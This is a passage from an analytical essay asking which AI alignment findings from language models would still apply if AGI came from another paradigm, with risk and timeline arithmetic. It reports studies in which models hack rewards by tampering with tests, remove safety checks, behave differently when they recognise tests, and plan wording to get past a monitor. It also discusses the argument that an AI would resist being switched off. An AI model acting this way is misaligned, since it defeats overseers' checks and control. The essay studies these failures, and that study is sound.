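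DeepMind defends the assumption against two objections. The first is that progress will stall. Shah and colleagues reply that progress so far has come from growth in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency, which can plausibly continue until about 2030 and will probably keep producing more capable systems. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Meanwhile, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language modelling about every eight months. They also cite a study that found no technical barrier to a training run in 2030 that uses 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did.

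The second objection is that a new paradigm will replace this one. In the plan, Shah and colleagues reply that the current paradigm has a large head start in money and expertise, that investors have less reason to fund alternatives while it keeps delivering, and that no alternative looks close to competitive. They admit that this isn't decisive, because science has had many paradigm shifts and rising costs could make a cheaper method attractive. Filan suggested a crude check. If the paradigm has lasted about 12 years, the chance of its being replaced in any one year might be around one in 12, which gives it a (11/12)⁵, or about 65%, chance of lasting another five years. This estimate ignores what is known about the technology, but it suggests that five years is a reasonable planning period and thirty is too long.

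How well DeepMind's plan would hold up depends on which objection is right. If progress stalls, much of the research loses its relevance, but the plan would "fail relatively gracefully" because the dangerous systems would not arrive either. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate, and DeepMind would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. Expecting a stall is therefore a reason for DeepMind to worry less, but expecting a new paradigm may mean it has more work to do, even if the critics making these predictions agree about ChatGPT's flaws.

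A successor could also fall between those two outcomes. It could learn and search, and so belong to the paradigm as DeepMind defines it, without learning from text. The plan's general aims would still make sense, but the individual findings would need checking.

### What a finding can depend on

Four features of today's training account for most of the alignment results discussed here: text imitation, reward for outcomes, gradient-based training, and strong optimisation of any kind, which also occurs in evolution and planning.

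We can judge whether a finding still applies by imagining the experiment repeated with one feature removed. If a result would disappear without human text, for example, we can learn little from it about a system that never learned from any. Researchers have rarely run such comparisons, so most of these judgments have to rely on what they know about the cause of the result.

### A villain from the training text

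In 2025 researchers found that a small amount of bad training in one area can make a language model malicious in many others, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 questions with incorrect answers, all from a single field such as health or car maintenance. They then tested it on 44 prompts mostly unrelated to that field. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

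To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separated the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They looked for features that the bad training had made more active, then turned these up and down. The one that stood out made the original GPT-4o malicious when turned up, and suppressed the malice in the badly trained versions when turned down. In ordinary web text, this feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona".

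Their explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate all sorts of characters, including villains. Bad car advice is the sort of thing a villain would give, so training on it makes the model more likely to imitate a villain when it answers other questions, such as how to make money quickly.

Other work supports the idea that the villain persona exists before narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular alignment questions before narrow training to predict its scores on those questions afterward. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also locates the persona in a model before it is trained to misbehave.

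OpenAI's researchers also produced the effect in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers without showing it examples of them. This doesn't show that the effect can occur without text imitation, because o3-mini had already learned from a huge amount of text, and the researchers suspect that the rewards brought out something already present in the model. A robot that had learned only from cameras and touch would probably have no villainous persona to bring out, though it could go wrong in other ways.

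In the same study, about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misaligned answers of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about both the misalignment and the fix. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths evened out, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. If something as superficial as length can change the result within one type of model, it would be rash to assume the result holds for a different type of AI.

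### Cheating for a higher score

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as the program that paused Tetris forever did. It is usually hard to measure because nobody knows exactly which successes were honest. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) avoided this difficulty by using problems that let them check separately whether a model's answer passed the tests and whether its mathematics was right. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples showed cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it beyond the original type of problem.

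A model that learns to cheat can also pick up other bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family that had trained on the same kinds of programming tasks. One copy's grader didn't detect when the model tampered with the tests, and by the end of training that copy was cheating about 80% of the time. The other copy had a strict grader and almost never cheated. Neither gave malicious answers to the 44 prompts, but the cheating model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have and removed safety checks that got in the way of its objective.

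*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a possible remedy by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers hoped that a model which learned to cheat wouldn't also conclude that it was a bad model. They taught it to cheat using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The documents didn't protect the model from wider misalignment.

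There are really two findings here, and they depend on different things. The tendency to exploit a flawed score is very general. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it with a simple formula. If r\* is how good an output really is and r̃ is the score it receives, the gap between them is

Δ = r\* − r̃

As with the gaps in LeCun's guardrails, a harder search reaches more of the outputs where r̃ can be high while r\* is low. This argument does not depend on the system producing text, or even on it using neural networks. The survey's examples include robots that fool a camera by exploiting its angle.

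It is harder to tell whether the spread from cheating to deception and sabotage depends on training on text. The OpenAI study found that one of the internal features behind the deception responds strongly to conversations in which one character lies to another. This suggests that text contributes to the spread, as it does in emergent misalignment. A system trained without text might learn only to cheat. Or it might learn that fooling the grader earns reward and apply that lesson widely, without ever having read about villains. We can't tell which from the existing experiments, because they all started with language models.

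### Knowing when it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only in tests would look safe until developers released it, so evaluation awareness makes every reassuring result harder to trust. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was being tested. The paper also studied six models with public weights and found that all of them distinguish internally between tests and real use, in at least some layers.

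How common the problem looks depends on how researchers measure it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counted only cases where a model mentioned a test in writing, and found extremely few. The paper treats this as a lower bound, since a model can know about a test without mentioning it in writing.

*SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some as single questions and others as long episodes in which the model controlled a simulated robot. Where their reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of the single questions and 6% of the robot episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accounted for most of these cases. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others.

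Suppose suspicion causes that whole difference, and that the model never suspects anything in real use. If it suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, the average in testing would be

0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%

The test would then understate the true rate by only three percentage points. If the model suspected a test in four fifths of episodes, the test would show 27%, which is twelve points too low. Occasional recognition of tests therefore matters little, but a model that nearly always recognises them could make the results worthless. The assumption about causes may well be wrong, though. In one episode the model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

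Part of this finding should carry over to other kinds of AI. Any system that understands its surroundings well could learn to tell a simulation from the real thing. But language models have read a great deal about how people test AI, which a system trained on video would have to work out for itself. A system that recognises a test may also have no reason to behave better during it, since that would depend on its goals.

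### Can language models do the safety research?

The most encouraging result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), who work partly at Anthropic. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of AI agents that did alignment research. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, checked the score and tried again. The ten failures to fix included deception, power seeking and reward hacking.

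For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. A method with shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring the hardest test.

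The best methods improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, including on a test that the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

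In a smaller trial that was closer to real practice, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours designing alignment training for an early version of Opus 4.8 and scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents can only work on failures that people already know how to measure, and that the experiments didn't check whether the improvements last through a lot of further reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects niceness to wear away during that further training. A high score would also be weak evidence of alignment if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, although in the trial on Opus 4.8 the team rejected any method that made the model more aware of tests.

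The particular fixes depend heavily on language models. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained a model on better answers that it had written itself, which requires a model that writes answers. But the agents, which are language models doing research, don't have to become AGI to be useful. If LeCun or Byrnes is right and another kind of AI becomes AGI first, the same agents could run experiments on early versions of it, as long as those versions took little compute to retrain and were easy to score. Byrnes expects only about two years between obscurity and superintelligence, so the agents might not have long to run them.

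### Reasoning that people can read

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which has helped researchers catch bad behaviour. After OpenAI rewarded o3-mini for writing insecure code, the model sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" character. In the study of automated researchers, one agent justified resubmitting an unchanged model by calling the score a lottery, and another planned how to describe its data so that the monitor wouldn't object.

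This is reassuring only while the reasoning is available and fairly honest. The GPT models in *SayDo* returned their reasoning too rarely for the researchers to conclude much about them. Shah and colleagues share Byrnes's worry that training against a monitor may only teach a model to hide its bad behaviour.

Readable reasoning depends on text almost by definition. A planner that compares predicted states of the world would also leave records, which engineers might learn to interpret, but they wouldn't be in English.

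### Which findings survive which critique

The table lists the six levels of critique, from narrowest to broadest, and shows whether each finding would still apply to the methods that the critic does not reject. The successor is assumed to contain no language model.

| Finding | Depends mainly on | Larger versions of today's models ruled out | Next-token models ruled out | Models trained mainly on text ruled out | Deep learning ruled out | All gradient training ruled out | All machine learning ruled out |
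|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bad training causes broad malice | Text imitation | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Systems exploit flaws in their scoring | Any strong optimisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cheating spreads to deception and sabotage | Reward for outcomes and text imitation | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Models can recognise tests | General ability, helped by text | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
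| Automated researchers can fix known failures | Gradient training and good tests | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Written reasoning exposes bad behaviour | Text imitation | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |

The entries depend heavily on the assumption about the successor. Marcus and Chollet would keep deep networks as a component, and Greenblatt expects developers to build the next method around a language model. If the successor does include either, most of the entries marked "No" should probably be "Partly", because the findings would still apply to that component. The entry for automated researchers in the last two columns is about their methods, and the agents themselves might still be useful assistants.

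These results fit the claim under test poorly. If it were right, doubts about language models would leave the alignment evidence intact, and only doubts about deep learning in general would undermine it. But two of the six findings no longer apply if AGI doesn't come from text, and others become weaker. The tendency to exploit a flawed score would remain a problem even if deep learning turned out to be a dead end. It makes more sense to consider what caused each finding than to treat "current alignment research" as a whole.

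### How far evidence can travel

Judging entries such as "Partly" requires some idea of how well findings carry over from one kind of AI to another, and reward hacking is a good test. One of the invented documents in *Shallow Beliefs* retells a real episode from 2016, when an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game ignored the finishing line and drove in circles to collect bonus points. That agent had no language and could only play its game. Ten years later, models that have learned from much of the internet tamper with the tests on their own programs, so reward hacking has persisted even though the network, the data and the task have all changed.

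Someone who dismissed the boat in 2016 because AGI would obviously not be a boat-racing program would have missed a useful warning. This is a good argument against throwing out all evidence from language models. But it is only one case, and people remember it because the problem came back. Presumably nobody learned anything about chatbots from many of the other quirks of that period's game-playing agents. Reward hacking also had an advantage over emergent misalignment, because its explanation never depended on how the agent worked.

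### Recalculating the estimate

The effect on a risk estimate is easiest to calculate with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so a 30% chance is odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if catastrophe isn't coming.

Suppose a forecaster put the conditional risk at 30% before she looked at any experiments on language models. If the experiments reassured her enough to halve the odds, her estimate fell to about 18%. If they alarmed her enough to double the odds, it rose to about 46%. Now a critic convinces her that AGI will come from something so different that none of the experiments apply. Her estimate for that path returns to 30%, which is an increase if the experiments had reassured her and a decrease if they had alarmed her.

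Usually some of the evidence will still apply. A simple way to allow for this is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power k between 0 and 1:

new odds = old odds × Lᵏ

When k is 1 the evidence counts in full, and when k is 0 it doesn't count at all.

| k | Estimate if the evidence halved the odds | Estimate if it doubled them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 34% |
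| 0 | 30% | 30% |

Choosing k still takes judgement. The formula is useful mainly because it lets the forecaster give each finding its own k, which can change the answer considerably. Suppose reward hacking doubled her odds of catastrophe, and the apparent niceness of language models divided them by three. Together they multiply the odds by 2/3, so her estimate for language models is about 22%. If the successor will learn from rewards and never imitate people, reward hacking should count in full (k = 1) and niceness not at all (k = 0). Her estimate for that path is then 46%. If she had used a k of 0.5 for both findings, she would have got 26%.

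The estimate could instead fall for someone whose main worry was emergent misalignment. If that evidence had tripled their odds, and a reassuring finding that still applies in full had halved them, discarding the emergent misalignment evidence would lower their estimate from 39% to 18%.

Findings with the same cause also shouldn't count several times. Three papers that all trace bad behaviour to the villain in the training text are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and all three stop applying if the successor isn't trained on such text.

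### Is losing the evidence good news?

If language models turn out not to be the path to advanced AI, a sceptic may argue that the worry about AI risk loses its support. For years the case for danger was mostly theory, and experiments on language models were supposed to provide scientific evidence for it. If those experiments no longer apply, she says, only speculation remains. She sees little point in preparing for a machine that nobody can test, because she thinks six months of research on a real system would be worth more than years of theorising beforehand.

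The usual reply is that losing the experimental evidence makes things worse. Many researchers with enormous funding would still be trying to build AGI, but developers would have spent years testing safety methods on one kind of system, and those methods might not work on the kind they ended up building.

The sceptic is right that experiments on language models can't support a worry about a quite different kind of system. Anyone who cites emergent misalignment as a reason to fear AGI should be prepared to drop that evidence if AGI won't learn from text. She is probably also right that research goes much faster once there is something to experiment on. But she assumes there will be enough time for that research once the first real system exists, and she overlooks that she would also have to drop the reassuring evidence from language models.

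The reply is right that safety methods are more than evidence, because losing a method that worked increases the actual danger, whatever anyone had estimated. This also complicates the calculation above, since a forecaster whose 30% already assumed good safety methods can't simply return to 30% when those methods stop working. But "worse" here means worse than if AGI had come from language models at the same date, which ignores the value of any delay. The reply also assumes that the methods worked well. And someone who makes it can't consistently give full weight to the alarming experiments while dismissing the safety methods that researchers tested on the same models.

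The two sides differ mainly in the estimate they started with. If the sceptic thought the risk was 1% before anyone ran an experiment, evidence that doubled the odds would only have taken her to about 2%. Dropping that evidence takes her back to 1%, and takes someone who started at 30% back to 30%. The sceptic may have good reasons for her 1%, but they have to be reasons to doubt the general risk argument, and the weaknesses of language models don't give her one.

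## Ask what remains if deep learning itself is not the path

Suppose deep learning fails and engineers instead write AGI by hand, with goals written in code and reasoning steps that a person can read. Current alignment research should matter least in this case, so the case is a good test of the claim that only doubts about deep learning in general could weaken the risk arguments based on that research.

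### Three arguments that need training

Much of the pessimism about neural networks comes from three arguments about how training works, none of which depends on the network learning from text.

One is that a network may learn a different goal from the one its developers had in mind. Gradient descent judges a network only by its loss on the training examples. Suppose developers train a warehouse robot to handle fragile parcels gently, and every fragile parcel in training happens to have a red label. A network that has learned to protect fragile things then behaves exactly like one that has learned to protect red labels:

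loss(fragile) = loss(red)

Training can't distinguish between the two, and the mistake shows only when a label falls off. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply to two AI optimists, applies similar reasoning to much more capable systems. If an agent wants something unrelated to people but understands that it needs a high score, it will get one, and training will then make it better at scoring without changing what it wants.

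The argument fails for a handwritten program, because a programmer wrote the goal and nobody has to guess what it is. But the programmer may have written the wrong goal, and the program still needs a way to recognise fragile parcels. If it uses a trained network for that, the network may have learned to detect red labels instead of fragility.

Another argument is that a model may behave well only while developers are training it. The blog Cold Takes describes a hypothetical model called Alex, which could earn more reward by exploiting its human judges' biases and ignorance than by being honest. The blog calls this "playing the training game". Gradient descent reinforces whatever scores best, so anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the game is claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent consistently falls short.

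A program that nobody trains cannot play the training game. It could still deceive people if its planner predicted that they would switch it off for pursuing its goal openly. But the deception would be a step in its plan, and engineers could find that step in the program's records.

The remaining argument is that people can't read a trained network. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes imagines a language model that reliably answers a certain prompt with "apple". Explaining why it didn't say "banana" might take decades. If the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, did something odd, its programmers could probably explain it quickly, often in minutes. The AI safety researcher Connor Leahy said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people "grow" neural networks and have no idea how they work, then changed this to "basically no idea" when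 the host called it a bit of an exaggeration. Even that is a little strong, since OpenAI's researchers did find the feature behind their models' malice, but finding one feature falls far short of explaining a whole decision.

Handwritten code removes most of this problem. A planner might still take a billion steps to reach a decision, and a person reading one step a second would need about 32 years to read them all. Engineers would need tools to search the record, but that should be easier than interpreting a network because each step has a definite meaning.

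The code might also become unreadable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that the goals people specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A handwritten program would have a reason to keep its goal, since changing it would make achieving it less likely. But the program could replace its reasoning with something faster that nobody can follow.

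### Giving up gradient descent does not make a system readable

Developers who gave up gradient descent might breed programs instead. They would run thousands of programs, keep the ones that scored best, change those at random and repeat. Like gradient descent, this procedure selects systems only by their results, so a program with the wrong goal and a high score would survive. The usual example is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet people want many other things and often use contraception. A bred program might also be no easier to read than a network.

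So the three arguments depend on developers choosing a system by its results without understanding how it works. Gradient descent is the most common way to do that, but not the only one. A critic of deep learning can set these arguments aside only if they also expect that people will write down the system's goals and be able to follow its reasoning. Few critics expect this of the whole system, and the arguments would still apply to any deep network that Marcus or Chollet kept as a component.

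Some pessimists would welcome a completely handwritten AGI. *Some quick thoughts*, by a campaigner for a moratorium on advanced AI, expects deep learning to produce a superintelligence that nobody understands and puts the chance that it soon kills everyone at about 80%. The campaigner would much prefer developers to design an AGI's workings by hand, without gradient descent. For someone with that view, good evidence that deep learning was a dead end and that handwritten AI would replace it should lower the conditional risk as well as push back the expected date of AGI.

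### The optimistic arguments go too

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay "AI is easy to control" (2023) puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Much of their case rests on developers' access to a neural network's workings. Parents can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers can inspect every weight in a network and calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they want, so they should be able to do better.

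Belrose and Pope also argue from this access that if a network were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the connections involved and reuse them to improve performance. They add that developers can reset a network and repeat an experiment exactly, which nobody can do with a person. And since each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, they think the process could continue up to very high levels of ability.

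*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* replies that having a model's weights is very different from understanding the model. *Some quick thoughts* also rejects the argument about murder plots, because a plot that doesn't increase the training loss gives gradient descent nothing to correct. The two sides disagree about what gradient descent does to a hidden goal, so neither claim bears on the risk if nobody uses gradient descent.

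A handwritten program would be easier to inspect but could be harder to adjust. No procedure would calculate the necessary changes, so someone would have to know which line to edit. The programmers would also lose networks' ability to learn human values from examples, which Belrose and Pope consider an advantage. *Some quick thoughts* guesses that a description of human values would take less than a gigabyte. But a gigabyte of plain text is about a thousand long novels, and the post doubts that anyone could easily write out such a description as a goal for an AI.

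#### Byrnes and Belrose disagree about what the essay needs

Byrnes thinks the essay stops applying much sooner. He asked its authors to say clearly that they would disavow it if the most powerful future AI is trained in a meaningfully different way from language models. They would then have to write a new essay about that AI, but they wouldn't have to say it is hard to control. Belrose flatly denied that the arguments need anything like a language model, and said they hold in a very wide range of cases, as long as developers align the AI by directly optimising its insides.

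The same doubts that are said to lower the risk could also weaken the arguments for optimism. Byrnes thinks doubts about language models are enough to set those arguments aside, while Belrose thinks the doubts would have to extend to direct optimisation.

Their disagreement about hidden plots shows what is at stake. Byrnes points out that a person can have a secret desire for years, and think millions of thoughts in the meantime, without the brain erasing it. He guesses that this is because brains, and the AI he expects, mainly adjust their desires by temporal-difference learning, a cruder method than gradient descent. In its simplest form, this changes the value V of a situation in proportion to a surprise:

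δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, and γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the system never acts on a desire, that desire may never lead to a surprise, so it may never change. Belrose replied that there is no reason to expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire, and that developers could still update the network directly.

They also disagree about experiments. Byrnes expects an AI whose weights keep changing while it works, so even reading the morning newspaper would put earlier test results in doubt. Belrose would test for this by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments. That seems a good answer for a few weeks of learning, but testing what an AI becomes after years of learning would be much harder. Belrose is right that access to the weights isn't special to language models, but that access gives less assurance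 when the system keeps changing, as Byrnes argues. In that case, doubts about language models do weaken the optimists' argument.

### The older argument does not mention networks

Alan Turing asked in 1951 where people would be if machines came to think more intelligently than humans. He considered switching such machines off but had little faith in that, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. *Superintelligence FAQ* made the case for concern when the AIs of the day were "good at a few simple games", so it can't have relied on evidence from chatbots.

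The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument more exact in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), before modern deep learning. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to protect itself, preserve its goals and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. His example was a robot that only wants to win at chess. Suppose it expects to win 100 more games if it lets its owner switch it off tonight, and 10,000 if it stops him. If it plans to maximise wins, it will stop him. An engineer reading its goal would find no mention of switches or owners, because the robot works out for itself that staying on leads to more wins.

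The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) generalised this argument, and one of his examples shows why a readable goal isn't necessarily a safe one. A superintelligence told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. The machine would be following its written goal exactly, so the harm would not come from a training error.

Handwritten goals would therefore solve about half of the alignment problem. *Some quick thoughts* separates the task of specifying a safe goal from the task of getting an AI to adopt it. If S is the chance that developers specify a safe goal, and A is the chance that the AI then adopts it, the chance of an AI with that safe goal is

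S × A

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 60% and A is 50% for a trained network, so the chance of success is 30%. A handwritten program would raise A to nearly 100%, and if S stayed the same, the chance of success would double to about 60%. But if programmers had to define every part of the goal themselves instead of letting a network learn it from examples, S might drop to 20%. The chance of success would then be about 20%, making the handwritten program more dangerous than the network. So even if deep learning were proven to have failed, we wouldn't know whether the conditional risk had gone up or down.

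Someone could also write a dangerous goal on purpose. Byrnes and Belrose disagree about this risk, but neither's argument depends on how the AI works. Byrnes lists reasons people would build an AI strongly motivated to achieve some result, including winning a war, making money, or seeing what happens. Even if there were an easy technical way to control AI, he expects some people wouldn't use it, and he leans towards thinking humanity would not survive. Belrose answered that good people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for millennia, so good AIs could probably do the same with rogue ones.

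This makes the older argument durable but limits how much it can establish. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists gaps in one version of it. A forecaster who can no longer use any evidence from neural networks still has the older argument, but without a design to study, she will find it hard to say whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

### Gary Marcus's reasons for doubting extinction

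Marcus is the best-known critic of deep learning who has put a number on the risk of extinction. He has argued for 25 years that neural networks alone will never be enough, according to the newsletter *AI Skeptic Gary Marcus Endorses Claude Code*, and he wants to combine them with methods such as explicit rules. AGI Friday's *Boom XOR Bust* reports that he now expects AGI to be at least a decade away. If his risk estimate followed from this critique, it should have changed only when his view of the technology changed.

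In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he didn't sign the short statement that spring which called the risk of extinction a global priority. According to the Taipei Times, he told an interviewer in June that he wasn't that concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete. But he worried that companies were building systems they couldn't control well. In one of his scenarios, someone uses AI to manipulate the markets, the victims blame Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war.

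In May 2025 Marcus told Shapira that catastrophe was likely but extinction vanishingly unlikely. Two months later, he raised his estimate to "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. Elon Musk's company had just released Grok 4, which praised Hitler, and Musk had said he would like to be alive to see what AI did even if it turned out badly. Marcus feared that a powerful and reckless person would spread a poorly controlled AI around the world. He didn't say language models had turned out better than he thought. His estimate rose a great deal while his critique of language models stayed the same, so most of the estimate must depend on something other than that critique.

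Much of it comes from his confidence in people, who are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. Those traits would be equally reassuring if language models did become AGI. They are also a better argument against extinction than against disempowerment, because a population that is hard to kill could still lose control of its governments and economies.

Marcus's 3% is hard to compare with other estimates because his essay starts with literal extinction and ends with an AI that causes "significant harm to the world". He says his figure is lower than most people's in the industry. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Musk has put the risk as high as 20% and that Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could also mean something short of extinction.

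Gary Marcus's critique is more relevant to alignment, where it makes the outlook worse. At a conference in December 2025, he said that "you can't really align" language models, which hallucinate even when developers tell them not to and may do harm despite instructions. He called for "a much stronger solution to the alignment problem", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. If he is right, language models are less able to take over the world than their makers fear, but also less safe to put in charge of weapons. He had warned in July that armed forces were starting to use them.

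The critique does support Marcus's view of the next few years. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Marcus told readers not to worry about that scenario in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), though he said that many other risks were real. If AGI is at least ten years away, it can't kill everyone by 2030.

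Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* took Marcus to mean that Coxon's warning was too early but not implausible. In the passage it quotes, Marcus disagreed with Coxon about timing and called only Coxon's account of the "dangerous thought processes" inside the two companies plausible.

So someone who accepts Marcus's critique has good reason to lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2030. To lower it for the period after AGI arrives, they would need his argument about human resilience, or evidence that his combined systems would be easier to align. He suggests one way they might be. He doubts that training data alone can align a system that isn't "cognitively rich enough to represent and reason about moral principles", and a system with explicit rules could have such principles written in. But if that system relied on a neural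 network to recognise harm, it would face the same difficulty as LeCun's guardrails.

### The source of the goals matters more than the level

Byrnes thinks a planner that learns from rewards would be about equally dangerous with or without deep learning. That is a problem for ranking critiques by how much of AI they rule out, so the table instead sorts systems by where their goals come from.

| Source of the goals | Example with gradient descent | Example without it | Main worry |
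|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from people | A language model after pre-training | A program that looks up what people did in similar situations | It copies bad behaviour too |
| Learned from rewards | MuZero, the game-playing program | A program bred for high scores | It wants something that only went along with the reward |
| Written by programmers | LeCun's planner, with its learned world model | A planner built on logic | The written goal leaves out something important |

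The systems in each row raise the same worry despite using different methods, and each column, whether for deep learning or its alternatives, covers three different worries. Byrnes's concern also varies within deep learning. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he says he would be slightly less worried about AI if he believed language models were enough for transformative AI. For some other systems that might still count as deep learning, he thinks safety researchers would need the older ideas about agents and their goals more than anything they have learned from chatbots.

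The method still matters because it determines whether developers can use gradient descent to correct a system, and it affects how easily they can interpret it. The source of the goals can also be mixed, as in a language model that is trained first to imitate people and then on rewards. Even so, moving AGI from one row to another changes the alignment problem more than replacing gradient descent alone.

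The claim under test is therefore right about the three arguments from training, because doubts about language models alone don't remove them. But doubts about deep learning remove them only if the critic also expects people to write the system's goals and to be able to follow its reasoning. A critic who accepts deep learning but expects goals to come from rewards instead of human text can undercut much of the reassurance from current models. Marcus's call for systems that reason about moral principles doesn't settle where their goals would come from, because a system can represent a principle without having the goal of following it.

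## Estimate how long the delay would be

Marcus's confidence about the next few years depends on AGI being at least ten years away, but that estimate doesn't follow from his critique of neural networks. Even if someone proved that language models can never become AGI, another method could still succeed in 2029 or 2129. To estimate when AGI will arrive, a critic also has to forecast when another method would succeed.

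The length of the delay also depends on what a person expected beforehand:

delay = expected date of AGI without language models − expected date of AGI by any method

Suppose a forecaster expected AGI in 2031, and a critic persuades her that it will instead come from another method in 2035. The delay is the four years between those dates, not the nine years from now until 2035. For someone who never expected much from language models, there is hardly any delay.

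### Scott Alexander's rule

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates how long the successor would take to arrive without knowing what it is. He considers only how big an advance it would have to be, then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

The rule can be derived in a few steps. Suppose a paradigm lasts T years in total before an equally large advance comes along, and t years have passed so far. If nobody knows whether the paradigm is near its beginning or its end, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The advance comes within the next x years if T is less than t + x, which means that t/T is greater than t/(t + x). The chance of that is

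1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x)

The chance is one half when x equals t, and one quarter when x is a third of t. Alexander dates language models to 2017, so t is 9, which gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so t is 16, which gives an even chance of an advance as large as that one within 16 years and a one-in-four chance within about five.

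He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another breakthrough on this scale should give a 25% chance that someone will find it in the next three to five years. Many people who trust language models expect AGI about that soon, so he sees no excuse for putting off the problem.

Alexander leaves out that the same rule gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 3t, which is 27 years for language models and 48 for deep learning. Anyone who uses the rule to argue that a new paradigm could arrive by 2029 also has to accept a 25% chance that it arrives after 2053. Alexander calls the rule a useful upper bound, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AIs will soon be helping them. That may be right, but the claim that progress will be faster than the rule predicts needs separate evidence.

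### Which landmark to count from

The result depends heavily on the choice of landmark. The table applies the rule to five entries in Alexander's list.

| Landmark | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 25% chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |
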